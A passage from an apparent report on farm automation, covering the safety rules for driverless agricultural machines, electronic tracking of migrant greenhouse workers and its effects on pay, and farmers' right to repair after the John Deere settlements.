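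People who supervise machines also tend to work alone. Someone supervising several robots in a vineyard at night may have nobody nearby to notice a fall. A phone helps only if the injured person can reach it and has a signal. Regular check-ins cost little, but at night someone has to stay awake to answer them.

Detection systems can miss a person or stop unnecessarily for a shadow or a tall weed. Making the system more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false stops, and a farmer who loses an hour a day to false stops has a reason to want it less sensitive. Detection is also difficult on farms because people crouch behind leaves, lie under equipment and get covered in dust.

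Even a very low error rate adds up over many encounters. Suppose a machine encounters a person 50 times a day for 200 days a year, and its sensors miss the person once in every 10,000 encounters. It will miss someone about once a year on average, and a fleet of ten will miss someone about ten times a year. Most misses will hurt nobody, because the person steps aside. The danger grows when workers have seen the machines stop thousands of times and no longer think they need to step aside.

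### What the EU and international rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on machinery will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It regulates how manufacturers design and build machines, while member states may set their own rules to protect the workers who use them. Machines already on the market under the old directive may stay there, so workers will use them for many years.

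The machinery regulation covers equipment mounted on ordinary farm tractors, but the tractors themselves fall under a separate law. A purpose-built weeding robot therefore has to meet the regulation's requirements, while a driverless version of a conventional tractor may not have to.

Under the regulation, manufacturers must first remove hazards where they can, then add protection, and only then rely on warnings and training. Its definition of an operator includes people who clean and repair a machine, so manufacturers must design for them as well as for the person at the screen. For driverless machines, the instructions must describe how the machine travels, where it works and where the danger zones are. Ride-on sprayers must have filtered cabs or equivalent protection.

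CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, says the regulation also allows for a supervisor who can stop or restart the machine, which must send that person information and alerts.

Under the regulation, an independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" before the manufacturer can sell the machine. It is less clear whether this covers neural networks that manufacturers train once and then leave unchanged, which many person-detection systems use. Manufacturers can assess other devices for detecting people themselves if they follow recognised EU standards in full.

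Some of the requirements also concern strain. Designers must take into account the principles of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. The first is relevant to a conveyor that sets a picker's pace, and the second to a person watching eight sprayers. These principles aim to reduce discomfort and stress as far as possible, but they set no numerical limits, and the manufacturer cannot control whether a grower speeds up the belt after buying the machine.

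The international standard for such machines is ISO 18497, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), which replaced a 2018 version. Its first part covers start-up, alarms, obstacle protection, the zone where a machine may operate, monitoring, and what happens when something fails. It applies to both partly automated and driverless machines.

The drafters chose not to use the six levels of automation applied to self-driving cars, because farm machines combine too many functions for a single level to describe the risk. A tractor might steer itself, for example, while a person controls a dangerous implement behind it. The drafters set general principles and left detailed requirements to further standards for particular machines. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

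### California's rule on an operator at the controls

California regulates how farm machines are used. A rule from the 1970s requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Regulators wrote it to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers jumping off moving tractors. In 2022, staff of the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted that federal rules don't specifically address driverless farm machines.

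The rule has an exception for slow machines. The operator may stand somewhere other than the driving seat if the machine moves at no more than 2 miles an hour and the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls. The operator must also see the path ahead, reach the controls without climbing over anything, and be able to stop the machine. The exception suits a harvest platform moving slowly along a row, but not one person supervising several sprayers.

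In 2024, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, issued a memo saying that farms could use driverless machines if no workers were in the zone of danger. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner believes the ultraviolet robots meet this condition because they run at night in empty fields. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her interpretation when The Mendocino Voice reported on the robots on 31 August 2026.

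The board rejected petitions to change the rule in 2019 and 2022. An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, officials and engineers then met three times, and staff set out four options in late 2025. The board could:

- allow only light, slow driverless machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing
- require Cal/OSHA's approval for each machine before commercial use, and reports of accidents and near misses
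- leave the rule alone and rely on case-by-case exemptions

By the end of August 2026, the board had not opened a formal rulemaking, and the rule was unchanged. Earlier in the year, the California Farm Bureau and its allies had taken the issue to the governor's office and legislative leaders.

### What growers and worker advocates argue

Growers say the rule keeps people in dangerous seats. Little called it "an absurd situation" that a machine can mow a park without a rider but can't do similar work on a farm. He wants California to accept machines that meet international safety standards, and doubts that Cal/OSHA has the staff to approve each model. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, said start-ups that raise only enough money for 18 months at a time would go out of business waiting for permits.

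Worker advocates dispute that removing the driver makes a field safer. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation argued for having both the new technology and an experienced operator on the vehicle. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation gave the example of a tractor whose system fails to detect a worker who steps or falls into its path while loading a bin. Growers usually respond that automation protects drivers, but this doesn't address Katten's example. Steiger's proposal would leave the operator exposed to rollovers and give up most of the labour savings.

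Their sharpest disagreement is over evidence. By June 2022, Monarch's tractors had run for more than 1,300 hours under a temporary exemption, and the company said there had been no accidents, injuries or close calls. The board's staff considered this too little data, and the arithmetic supports them. When nothing has gone wrong in n hours, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

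upper limit = 3 ÷ n

For 1,300 hours, this is about one accident every 430 hours. A tractor that averaged one accident every 1,000 hours would have about a 27% chance of finishing the trial without an accident.

Katten also said that a trained operator had to stay on the tractor during the trial. If so, the record showed how the software performed with a person ready to step in, not how it performs alone. Board members added that neither trial farm had a union and that workers there might be afraid to report problems.

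The trial never produced a much larger record. Monarch gave notice of 97 layoffs in November 2025, and The Mendocino Voice reports that the company has laid off its workforce. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, said unions wanted data from California workplaces that "cannot be collected under existing law".

Miiller has a point, because the rule prevents the normal use that would produce a safety record. But he overstates the difficulty, since Cal/OSHA can still grant experimental exemptions and manufacturers can collect data in other states and in empty California fields. John Shutske, a farm safety engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and other experts recommended recording near misses automatically, much as a flight recorder does. Near misses are far more frequent than injuries, so they can reveal a faulty detection system before it hurts someone.

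A staged approach would address many of both sides' concerns. Light, slow machines could work near people first, with mandatory near-miss records, and heavier ones could follow if the records were good. Vougioukas, the robotics researcher, told the board in 2022 that some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in real conditions. That is a reason to allow wider trials and to start them with machines that are unlikely to kill anyone.

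### Why injury records don't settle the question

The California committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving driverless tractors, in the state or abroad. Accident reports generally don't distinguish driverless tractors from conventional ones. Mendocino County doesn't register or inspect the machines, so its officials don't know how many are in use. Without the number of injuries or the hours worked, nobody can calculate an injury rate.

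Research on the wider effects is also patchy. *Automation, Climate Change, and the Future of Farm Work*, a 2023 review of 137 articles, found that only studies of milking robots had examined how automation affected farmers' wellbeing, and that research on workers' wellbeing "was not clearly available". However, the reviewers searched for articles that mentioned climate or environmental change as well as technology, so they could easily have missed a study of back strain on picking platforms.

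The argument that automation makes field work safer rests mostly on reasoning about where people stand and what they lift. That reasoning is strong for a driver who no longer has to ride a tractor on a steep slope, but much weaker for a picker who works faster beside a conveyor or a crew sharing a field with a machine that has to detect them. A lack of recorded injuries doesn't show that the crew is safe, because if a tractor ran someone over, the accident report might not record that it was driverless.

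## Electronic monitoring of hired farm workers

Farms may record how long each worker spends on every row. Electronic monitoring requires only a way to identify workers and a computer to add up their work, so farms can use it for jobs that no robot can yet do. Sperneac-Wolfer's *Towards "Techno-racial-fixes"*, which draws on fieldwork in Austria's high-tech greenhouses from 2021 to 2026, describes them as still dependent on people to tend the plants. Growers who can't replace these workers with machines have a reason to measure their work.

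### How a tracking terminal works

The most detailed description comes from Leamington, Ontario, which has the largest concentration of greenhouses in North America. About 10,000 migrant farm workers live in the surrounding county. Doggett, Ratto and Chandra (2024), in *Migrant Farmworkers' Experiences of Agricultural Technologies*, report that Spanish-speaking workers call the tracking system the *chequeadora*, from the verb for checking. Greenhouse workers described the same routine:

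1. The worker finishes a row and walks to a terminal. The terminals stand about 50 metres apart.
2. She taps it with a watch that contains a radio tag, or types in her employee number.
3. She selects the task she has just done, such as weeding or harvesting.
4. If she was harvesting, she enters the number of boxes she filled, and then starts the next row.

If the system also logs the time of each tap, an employer can easily work out a picker's speed. A picker who fills 12 boxes in the 20 minutes between two taps is working at 36 boxes an hour. But this figure doesn't show why a picker was slow. Her row may have had little ripe fruit, or she may have waited for an empty cart.

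Two workers said their employers had screens in the office showing everyone's progress. UFCW Canada's *The Status of Migrant Farm Workers in Canada, 2020* (2020), a report by the country's largest private-sector union, includes a photograph of one such screen. The screen lists more than 70 names, with red bars for workers below the quota and blue bars for those above it. According to the union, the bottom five workers lost two to three days of work and pay.

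Some workers carry a smartphone version, which can also show a supervisor where they are. One said that if he stopped moving, his supervisor would come and ask, "Why did you stay still for so long?"

### Scanners, scales, tractors and cameras

Barcode scanners track output without relying on figures that workers type into a terminal. Prause found that on some German farms, scanners link each box to the person who filled it and digital scales weigh it. Optical sorting machines may then grade the contents. The software calculates the wage from the weight, quality and hours worked. A manager who finds bruised fruit can trace it to one picker and use that information to train or blame her.

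One company said its software was used to manage more than 40% of Germany's seasonal workers. The software also handles contracts, payslips and social security, so not all of these workers necessarily have their speed tracked.

Harvesting machines can also record working time. A vegetable or fruit grower told Prause that when workers stopped for a cigarette, the machine recorded the break and the software deducted it from their paid hours. In the first year of testing, the system recorded 20 minutes less working time than the farm's previous method. If that was per worker per day, each worker lost about €3.17 a day at the minimum wage of early 2021, and the farm would have saved €95 a day on a crew of 30.

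The grower saw this as a way to keep labour costs down. Whether it was fair depends on what the machine counted as a break, because a worker who stops to smoke and one who waits for empty crates may look the same in the record.

Tractors produce similar records. A former employee of a large German farm described a boss who could see from his office where each tractor was, how fast it was moving and how quickly the driver turned at the end of the field, and could use this to compare drivers. The young, motivated ones ate their meals at the wheel to save time and competed with older colleagues who were less comfortable with the technology. These were permanent employees, so the pressure isn't limited to seasonal pickers.

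Cameras are common in Ontario's cannabis greenhouses, where employers use them to prevent theft. Ramsaroop (2019), in *Reality Check 101*, also reports cameras inside and outside workers' bunkhouses and fingerprint readers at greenhouse entrances. Ramsaroop is a founding member of the campaign group Justicia for Migrant Workers. One worker told him that her company had shared no policy on what it did with her fingerprints. She wondered whether it passed them to border officials or other employers, but had no evidence that it did and no way to find out.

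### What tracked workers in Ontario think of it

Doggett and colleagues surveyed 108 migrant farm workers in Leamington in 2022 and then interviewed 22 workers, 13 individually and nine in two groups. Among the horticultural workers surveyed, most of them in greenhouses, 72% named tracking as the digital technology that most affected their jobs, compared with 40% of workers in fields and orchards. The question did not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

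Of the 68 people most affected by tracking, 63% disagreed that it improved health and safety at work, and 55% did not want to keep working with it. About three in ten thought it improved the quality of their work, and a similar share said it helped them learn new skills.

Their answers about speed fit the critics' argument less well, since 35% agreed that tracking made them work faster and 39% disagreed. The wording may explain some of this. The other four statements described benefits, so some workers may have taken "speeds up how quickly I work" to mean that the technology was helpful.

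In the interviews, workers complained much more clearly about pace. A Guatemalan man who had spent 13 years in Canadian greenhouses said the work went at a tolerable speed until his employer introduced the terminals, and then became "faster, faster, faster, faster". He had carpal tunnel syndrome and a knee injury, and expected to stop working within about two years. Another man said that if he finished one row in 20 minutes and took longer over the next, a supervisor would tell him to hurry. Keeping up that pace in a hot greenhouse also adds to the heat strain described earlier.

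Two experienced Mexican workers were less troubled by the system. One, with 16 years in Canada, felt comfortable with it because "all the time, I am dominating". But he said that supervisors might send new workers home if they weren't fast enough within 15 to 20 days. Fast workers have little to fear from a ranking, which may be why the most experienced workers don't always support complaints about it. Guest workers often live with the people they compete against, so their housemates know when they lose a shift.

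Doggett and colleagues worked with migrant-rights groups and got advice from UFCW staff. They recruited people at community events and through other participants. This helped them reach workers whom most researchers never meet, but people in contact with such groups may have had more complaints than average, and the most frightened workers may have stayed away. All but two of the people surveyed were men and 102 were Mexican, so the results provide very little information about women or Caribbean workers.

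Only 12 of those surveyed had a daily quota, so the survey can't show how often employers suspend people who miss one. The evidence on suspensions comes from the interviews and the union.

The statistical comparisons are weak too. Doggett and colleagues ranked everyone's answers and tested whether one group tended to be more negative than another. They reported four differences, three of which met only a 10% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. Comparing three pairs of groups on five statements makes 15 possible tests, and at a 10% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" results.

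### What a slow week costs

The Guatemalan worker described how his employer used the figures. Everyone worked from Monday to Wednesday. The fastest workers then came in on Thursday and Friday to finish the job, while the slowest stayed in the bunkhouse without pay until the following Monday. He said he would be sent home if he was too slow again the next week.

Workers earned about 12 Canadian dollars an hour and worked about ten hours a day, so a three-day suspension cost them about $360. Two workers said that good performance brought a bonus of $10 to $15 a fortnight, so earning back that amount would take 24 to 36 fortnights. Workers in Canada's seasonal programme stay for up to eight months, or about 17 fortnights, and the highest bonus would total about $255 over that time.

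Frederick Taylor's steelworker, by comparison, earned about 60% more for meeting his target. Migrant farm workers in Canada average about 65 hours a week. At $12 an hour, that comes to $1,560 a fortnight, so a $15 bonus raises their pay by less than 1%. These greenhouses rely mostly on punishing slow work.

The term "digital Taylorism" is only partly accurate for farm tracking. Unlike Taylor's supervisor with a watch, a terminal records only the result, so workers still decide how to find and cut the fruit. Growers told Prause that they still needed skilled pickers and put considerable effort into training them. Tracking therefore reduces workers' control over their pace more than over their technique.

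Punishing the lowest-ranked workers also makes pay depend partly on luck. Suppose a greenhouse has 70 equally good pickers and suspends the bottom five each week. Some rows are better than others, so the pickers who happened to get the worst rows would lose shifts. Each picker would have a one in 14 chance of being suspended in any week, and the average picker would be suspended two or three times over a 34-week season. Even if everyone worked faster, five people would still be suspended each week.

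The greenhouse in the union's photograph also had a quota, so in principle a whole crew could avoid punishment by meeting it. Much of the photograph is hard to read, but rabble.ca, a Canadian news site, reported that the gap between the fifth-slowest worker and the sixth may have been as little as ten plants an hour. A gap that small could easily come from differences between the rows rather than between the workers.

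Workers told Doggett and colleagues that their supervisors' pay depended on output and labour costs. If so, supervisors gain when a job finishes early, while hourly workers lose hours by working faster. One man said his supervisor pushed the crew because he wanted Saturday off.

### How pay and visas change the effect of tracking

Under a plain hourly wage, employers have a reason to monitor workers because slow picking costs them money, but workers have little reason to welcome monitoring because picking faster earns them nothing extra. One Ontario worker said that colleagues disliked the terminals because they believed they were paid for their hours, not for what they produced in a day.

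A piece rate already rewards speed, so pickers may push themselves to work faster without a supervisor. They also have their own reason to want an accurate count. But if the law guarantees a minimum wage, employers can still use tracking against slow workers.

German growers usually pay seasonal workers the minimum wage plus extra for output above a threshold that the employer sets. If the threshold is ten boxes an hour and the minimum wage is €9.50, a picker who fills ten boxes an hour costs the grower 95 cents a box. One who fills eight still earns €9.50, so each box costs €1.19. The minimum wage protects the slower picker's pay this season, but the grower can see from the records who costs more. Growers told Prause that performance could affect who gets a contract the following year.

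UFCW Canada, a union, says guest workers' contracts in Canada require hourly pay, but many employers set quotas as if for piecework and pay nothing extra for exceeding them. It says some quotas allow one hour for work that would take about two if people followed all the health and safety rules. That is the union's own estimate, but it is plausible that such quotas push workers to skip precautions, because the terminal records the time they save but not the precautions they skip.

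Tied visas make all of these penalties harder to resist, because most guest workers can't leave for another farm. Since 2019, guest workers in Canada who suffer abuse have been able to apply for a one-year open permit, which lets them change employers. By 2020, UFCW Canada had helped with more than 60 successful applications in which workers reported piece rates as part of the abuse. But workers have to prove abuse to get the permit, and they may have nowhere to work the following season.

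Many farm workers depend on one employer for the right to stay in the country. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘This is the new slavery’* reports that nearly 80,000 migrants worked in Canadian farm jobs in a single year under the guest-worker programme. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that the use of guest-worker visas in Monterey County, California, has increased five-fold in a decade. The UC Santa Cruz report doesn't cover tracking, but it shows that more farm workers are now in this position.

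### Do digital records make wages more accurate?

Growers have a reasonable case for digital records. A foreman who keeps records in a notebook can miscount boxes, credit them to a friend or write down fewer hours than someone worked. A German grower and a digital farming company told Prause that employers can no longer cheat once software records time and output automatically. Some farms also want to identify their best workers so they can pay them more.

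Richard Lee, who heads the Ontario Greenhouse Vegetable Growers, similarly said in CBC News' *Canada* (2023) that tracking helps farms find efficiencies and trace food safety problems, and that farms can use it to reward employees. Tracing a contaminated box may well require knowing where it came from and who handled it, but it doesn't require a screen that ranks the whole crew. Growers could keep the records for food safety without using them for discipline.

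The main weakness in the growers' case is that workers often can't see the records. A picker can compare a foreman's paper tally with her own count, but when a digital scale is linked to an office computer, she may see only the final wage. Labour organisations in Germany told Prause that seasonal workers increasingly feared employers were using these tools to cheat them. Prause found no proof that anyone in Germany was doing so.

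A farm worker and organiser in Canada told Ramsaroop that the machines regularly misread people's cards, which affected their pay. Other workers complained about missing rest periods and wrong pay rates. Neither Ramsaroop nor the workers give an error rate, so it is unclear from their accounts whether mistakes are more common than they were with paper records.

Rounding can also cost workers money without any malfunction. If a clocking system counts time in 15-minute blocks, someone who arrives at 6:01 may start earning only at 6:15. Venkatesh (2025), in *The Racialized Treadmill of Robotic Agriculture*, argues that a worker with two breaks in a ten-hour day can lose at least an hour's pay this way. The loss reaches an hour only if the system also rounds clock-out times down. Clocking in one minute late at the start of the day and after each break loses a worker 42 minutes' pay, or $8.40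 at $12 an hour.

Venkatesh co-directs a legal clinic for migrant farm workers, and her paper is an openly critical draft. The rounding of work time is easy to check, however, because it shows in a farm's software settings. A fair system would pay by the minute or round in both directions. According to Venkatesh, Ontario doesn't regulate the size of the time blocks.

Small weighing errors also matter when pay depends on output. If a scale reads 100 grams too low on a five-kilogram box, a picker on a pure piece rate loses 2% of her pay, which she is unlikely to notice from day to day. A receipt for each delivery would let her check the total and protect an honest employer from a false accusation. The growers' claim that digital records prevent cheating is much more convincing where workers get a copy.

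### What newer studies of workers add

Doggett and three colleagues later followed five Mexican men between their own farms in Oaxaca and Veracruz and greenhouses in Ontario, in 2022 and 2023. The CHI 2026 map's summary of *Prism of Labour* reports that people at home recognised the men as skilled farmers, but that Canadian employers classified them as unskilled, and that surveillance reinforced this label. Their experience shows how measuring speed can help to hide skill, since a terminal that records boxes per hour doesn't record what a worker knows about plants. Five men can't represent all greenhouse workers.

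Giving workers their own data may not help much if they can't act on it. A picker who learns from a watch that she is overheating still needs permission to slow down, and may lose pay if she does. *Normalizing Grit* describes part of a project on heat stress in which researchers gave personal tracking devices to three strawberry workers in California for six weeks. Its subtitle refers to the "futility" of such devices for farm workers.

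### What the law requires of farms

Ontario requires any employer with 25 or more employees on 1 January to have a written policy on electronic monitoring. The rule still applies, according to Canada Employment & Human Rights Law's *Electronic monitoring policy* (2026). The policy must state whether the employer monitors people electronically and, if so, how, in what circumstances and for what purposes. Employers must give a copy to all employees, including agency workers, according to the Government of Ontario's *Written policy on electronic monitoring of employees*.

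The rule requires employers to disclose electronic monitoring but does not limit it, according to National Law Review's *Ontario Employers Now Required to Have Written Electronic Monitoring Policies*. A farm can state in its policy that it tracks output to improve efficiency, then use the same figures to suspend workers. Employees can complain to the labour ministry if they receive no policy, but not if their employer breaks the policy, National Law Review adds. In the year after the rule took effect, Doggett told rabble.ca that many farm workers had not yet seen a policy.

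Ontario's other employment rules give farm workers little protection against a fast pace. People employed on a single fruit or vegetable farm generally have no right to daily rest periods, eating periods, overtime pay or a limit on their hours, according to the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Agriculture, growing, breeding, keeping and fishing*. Harvesters have additional rights to wage statements and a minimum wage, with special rules for piecework, according to the Government of Ontario's *Agricultural employees*. A wage statement helps with disputes, but a worker who wants to challenge the total still needs some record of her boxes or hours.

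The European Union's AI Act will add duties for employers who use high-risk AI, which includes systems used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, to assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or to decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, and put competent people in charge of overseeing it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

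Many farm systems may fall outside the act even then, because it defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results and excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A program that ranks pickers by boxes picked per hour does only simple arithmetic. Software that learned to predict which pickers would be slow next week would probably count as AI, although the ranking could do a picker just as much harm.

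EU data protection law already applies to both kinds of system. A worker can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including her output and hours. The employer normally has a month to reply, so someone on a six-week contract may have gone home before the answer arrives. Automatic access during the contract would be far more useful to seasonal workers than a right to request the records.

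In the United States, farm workers "remain excluded from important labor protections granted to industrial workers", according to *Constructed, Constricted, and Contested Fields*, a paper presented in August 2026. For example, the federal law that protects collective bargaining does not cover them, although some states, including California, have their own farm labour laws.

### What unions could negotiate

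A union could bargain over how an employer uses the figures even where the law allows monitoring. An agreement could ban unpaid suspensions for slow work, give every picker a daily copy of her record, or require a person to check the reason for a low figure before anyone acts on it. This would be difficult in Ontario, where farm labour law lets workers form associations but gives them no right to bargain collectively. UFCW Canada wants that changed and also wants the provinces to end piece rates and quotas on farms.

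Elsewhere in Canada, the union has organised guest workers on farms in Manitoba, Quebec and British Columbia, where workers at a nursery in Abbotsford won an agreement in 2010. A year later, the union accused the nursery and the Mexican consulate of blacklisting union supporters to keep them from returning. Workers without a union take a greater risk. Greenhouse Canada's *Union calls on Ford government to include ag workers* reports that five Jamaican workers in Ontario were sent home after a one-day strike over sewage in their housing.

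The workers Doggett and colleagues interviewed had more modest requests. One wanted the government to check on supervisors who put too much pressure on their crews. Another, a civil engineer from Mexico who had worked in greenhouses for five years, wanted employers to explain to new arrivals what the terminal was for. Some of his colleagues had been racing each other to record more boxes because they believed this would earn them a better job.

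## Farmers' control over their machines, data and decisions

Growers who track their pickers keep records that the pickers can seldom check, but growers are often in the weaker position when they deal with their own suppliers. The company that built a farmer's tractor may control the software she needs to repair it, store the data it collects, and sell her the program that recommends how much fertiliser to spread. Many farmers say such systems have given them better information and freer days. Some also have less control than before, and the clearest evidence of this comes from repairs.

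### How software can block a repair

A modern tractor contains several small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the engine and the transmission. If a sensor reading falls outside the expected range, the control unit stores a fault code and may cut the engine's power to prevent damage or limit pollution. Farmers call this reduced-power state "limp mode". Replacing the faulty part doesn't always restore full power, because someone may also have to clear the code, run a test or "pair" the new part, which means registering it in the software so that the control unit accepts it. If only dealers have the software for these steps, a farmer with the right part and tools still can't finish the repair.

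Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, was working up to 22 hours a day at planting time when his tractor displayed an error code. The tractor could no longer burn off the build-up in its exhaust system, according to O'Reilly, who ran a right-to-repair campaign at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The group's *Why Farmers Need Right to Repair* (2022) describes how Wilson had to call a dealer's technician, who ordered an exhaust harness. When it arrived the next day, the technician came back to fit it and clean the plug that connects it to the control unit. Wilson could probably have done both jobs himself, but he didn't have the dealer's software for finding the fault.

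Farmers who depend on dealers also have fewer to choose from. John Deere, the largest US maker of farm machinery, had 1,357 farm dealerships in 2022, and 82% of them belonged to chains with seven or more locations, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Deere in the Headlights II* (2022). A farmer who dislikes one dealer's prices may therefore find that the next-nearest dealer has the same owner.

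### What a day's stoppage costs

The cost of a breakdown depends mostly on the season and the weather. A lost day costs farms using 12-row equipment about $2,400 at planting and $900 at harvest, according to an estimate that the software seller Whip Around attributes to Iowa State University in *How Enterprise Agriculture Operations Reduce Equipment Downtime During Critical Harvest Windows*.

Suppose a fault code stops a combine harvester for two days while the farmer waits for a dealer's technician, and each day of delay costs $900. A farmer told Fox Business that a visit can cost as much as $1,000 (*American farmer demands right to repair own equipment amid soaring costs*), which would bring the total to $2,800. If a local mechanic with the same software could have come after half a day and charged $500, the total would have been $950. Locking local mechanics out of the software therefore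 cost the farmer $1,850. Campaigners don't always separate this from the $950 that the breakdown would have cost anyway.

Some farmers report far larger losses. A combine in Kansas kept dropping into idle, and its owner waited five days for a technician to make a simple fix, No-Till Farmer reports. Bad weather was delaying the harvest, and he estimated his losses at $85,000 a day, or $425,000 total. At $7 a bushel, a wheat price used in Ag Proud's *How much do equipment breakdowns really cost farmers*, each day's loss would equal about 12,000 bushels. A storm that ruined a standing crop could cause a loss that large, but it would be unlikely on an ordinary dry day. Even a 12-hour breakdown can push the harvest into a rainstorm that delays it by several more days, according to Ag Proud.

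The national figure that politicians quote is much less reliable than these individual accounts. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the National Farmers Union, which both campaign on repair restrictions, surveyed 53 farmers in 14 states. These farmers lost an average of $3,348 a year because of the restrictions, according to FERN, a news organisation that covers food and farming. The groups scaled this up to more than $3 billion a year nationally, equivalent to about 900,000 farms each losing that amount, and added $1.2 billion for excess repair costs. The *FARM Act One Pager* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, repeats the combined $4.2 billion in support of a federal repair law. Such a small survey by campaigners can show that some farmers lose money, but it can't support a national total.

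### The case against John Deere

In January 2025, five states and the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Deere. They alleged that Deere made the only software that could do every electronic repair on its machines and gave the full version only to authorised dealers. They also argued that this restriction brought dealers other work (Ferguson, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). A farmer who has to call a dealer to clear a fault code may well let the same technician do repairs that don't need the software.

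Deere called the lawsuit baseless and said it could not monopolise repairs because it doesn't provide them directly (Raza, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, 2026). Dealers are separate businesses, but Deere can still profit from their repairs because it sells them parts. An economist hired by farmers in a separate case concluded that Deere had the market power and financial incentive to shut out competing repairers (DTN, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*, 2026).

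Manufacturers, including Deere, have also defended the restrictions by citing safety and pollution. Someone with full access to the software could switch off emissions controls or raise an engine's power beyond what the rest of the tractor can safely handle. That is a good reason to stop people from rewriting the software, but a poor one for stopping an owner from clearing a fault or pairing a part, which dealers' mechanics could already do.

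Deere settled with the FTC and the states on 8 July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), it must offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. They will be able to:

- read and clear fault codes
- replace control units and reprogram them
- restart a machine after an emissions shutdown, in connection with a repair
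- search the troubleshooting advice that Deere writes for dealers
- do diagnostics and reprogramming without an internet connection, which matters in fields with no signal

Deere had to provide most of these functions immediately and has until 31 December 2026 to provide some others, including offline work and part of the troubleshooting advice. Its dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. The terms last ten years and cover future machines with built-in electronics, so they should also apply to driverless tractors. Deere admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to comply while the judge considered the order. According to the FTC, the order has the force of law only once the judge signs it.

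The order still allows delays in farmers' access to some repair tools and functions. Farmers can demand a new repair tool only after it has reached more than half of Deere's US dealer locations. Ferguson explains that a tool is past the trial stage by then, but a farmer could still spend a season without one that nearly half of the dealers use. Deere also needs an outside engine supplier's permission to open some functions on a limited number of models, and there is no fixed date for that.

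The price has to be "fair and reasonable", judged on seven factors, including what dealers pay, Deere's own costs, competitors' prices and what farmers can afford. Farmers may therefore still pay more than dealers do, although 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* praises the order for basing the price on what dealers pay.

Denver Caldwell, Deere's head of customer support, called the agreement "good news for our customers" in AgriNews' *John Deere reinforces commitment to diagnostic and repair tools for farmers* (2026).

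### The farmers' own settlement

The FTC settlement gives farmers no money. A separate class action settlement, in a case farmers filed in 2022, would pay $99 million to people who bought repairs for large Deere equipment from Deere or its dealers between January 2018 and May 2026. People who have since sold the equipment can still claim, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Deere would also have to provide repair tools on fair and reasonable terms for ten years, as Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026) explains. The class action settlement limits changes to core software and factory performance settings, according to RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*. These limits partly address manufacturers' worry about tampering.

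The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in May and saw "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness", according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval*. He will hold a hearing on final approval on 19 January 2027.

Many farmers are less satisfied. About $79 million would be left after legal fees, or about $395 each if 200,000 farmers shared it, 404 Media reports. On a 500-acre farm, that is 79 cents an acre for more than eight years of repairs. Class members who do nothing get no payment and lose the right to bring their own claims on the issue, according to News From The States.

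Jared Wilson, the farmer with the exhaust fault, is among those challenging the process. According to Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, he checked the claims records of his own farm and 12 others and found missing invoices, duplicates, and repairs dated after the farmers had sold the machines. Because the fund is fixed, these errors can shift money from one farmer to another. Wilson asked the court to suspend the deadlines, and it scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December.

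### Repair laws and voluntary promises

In 2023, Colorado became the first US state to pass a right-to-repair law for farm equipment. State laws can cover every manufacturer, whereas the two settlements bind only Deere. Farmers can have the same trouble with other makers' machines. No-Till Farmer describes a Colorado farmer who lost three days of wheat seeding when his used Steiger tractor broke down. The technician spent 20 minutes adding missing computer code and charged $950.

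Deere and other manufacturers had earlier tried to avoid legislation by signing memoranda with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. They promised to sell farmers manuals and repair software. But farmers had no legal remedy if a company broke its promise, and a company could withdraw with as little as 15 days' notice, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Service Obstructor* (2023). The FTC order is much stronger because Deere has to report complaints to the regulator, which can ask the court to punish violations.

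### Who holds the farm's data

Willie Cade, a longtime repair campaigner, told 404 Media that the claims process in the farmers' settlement depends on records of labour hours that only Deere holds. If he is right, farmers need Deere's data to show what its repair policy cost them. Farmers can face similar problems with data from their own fields.

A combine often sends its yield readings over a mobile network to the manufacturer's servers, where software turns them into a map. The farmer logs in to an account to see the map and may be able to download it, but the company stores the original records and sets the terms for using them.

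In most countries, nobody can own a fact, such as the yield of a particular acre, in the way they own a tractor, so contracts settle most of the practical questions about who controls farm data. Even if a contract states that the data belongs to the farmer, it may also let the supplier use it to improve products, combine it with other farms' data and share it with partners. A farmer who refuses these terms may lose the functions she bought the machine for.

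Critics fear that suppliers and landowners will use such records against farmers. A seed company that knew which farms earned the most from its seed could charge them more, and a landowner who saw a tenant's yields could raise the rent. These fears are reasonable but mostly predictions. Most farmers can't tell whether a price they were offered reflected their own data, so such pricing could go unnoticed for a long time.

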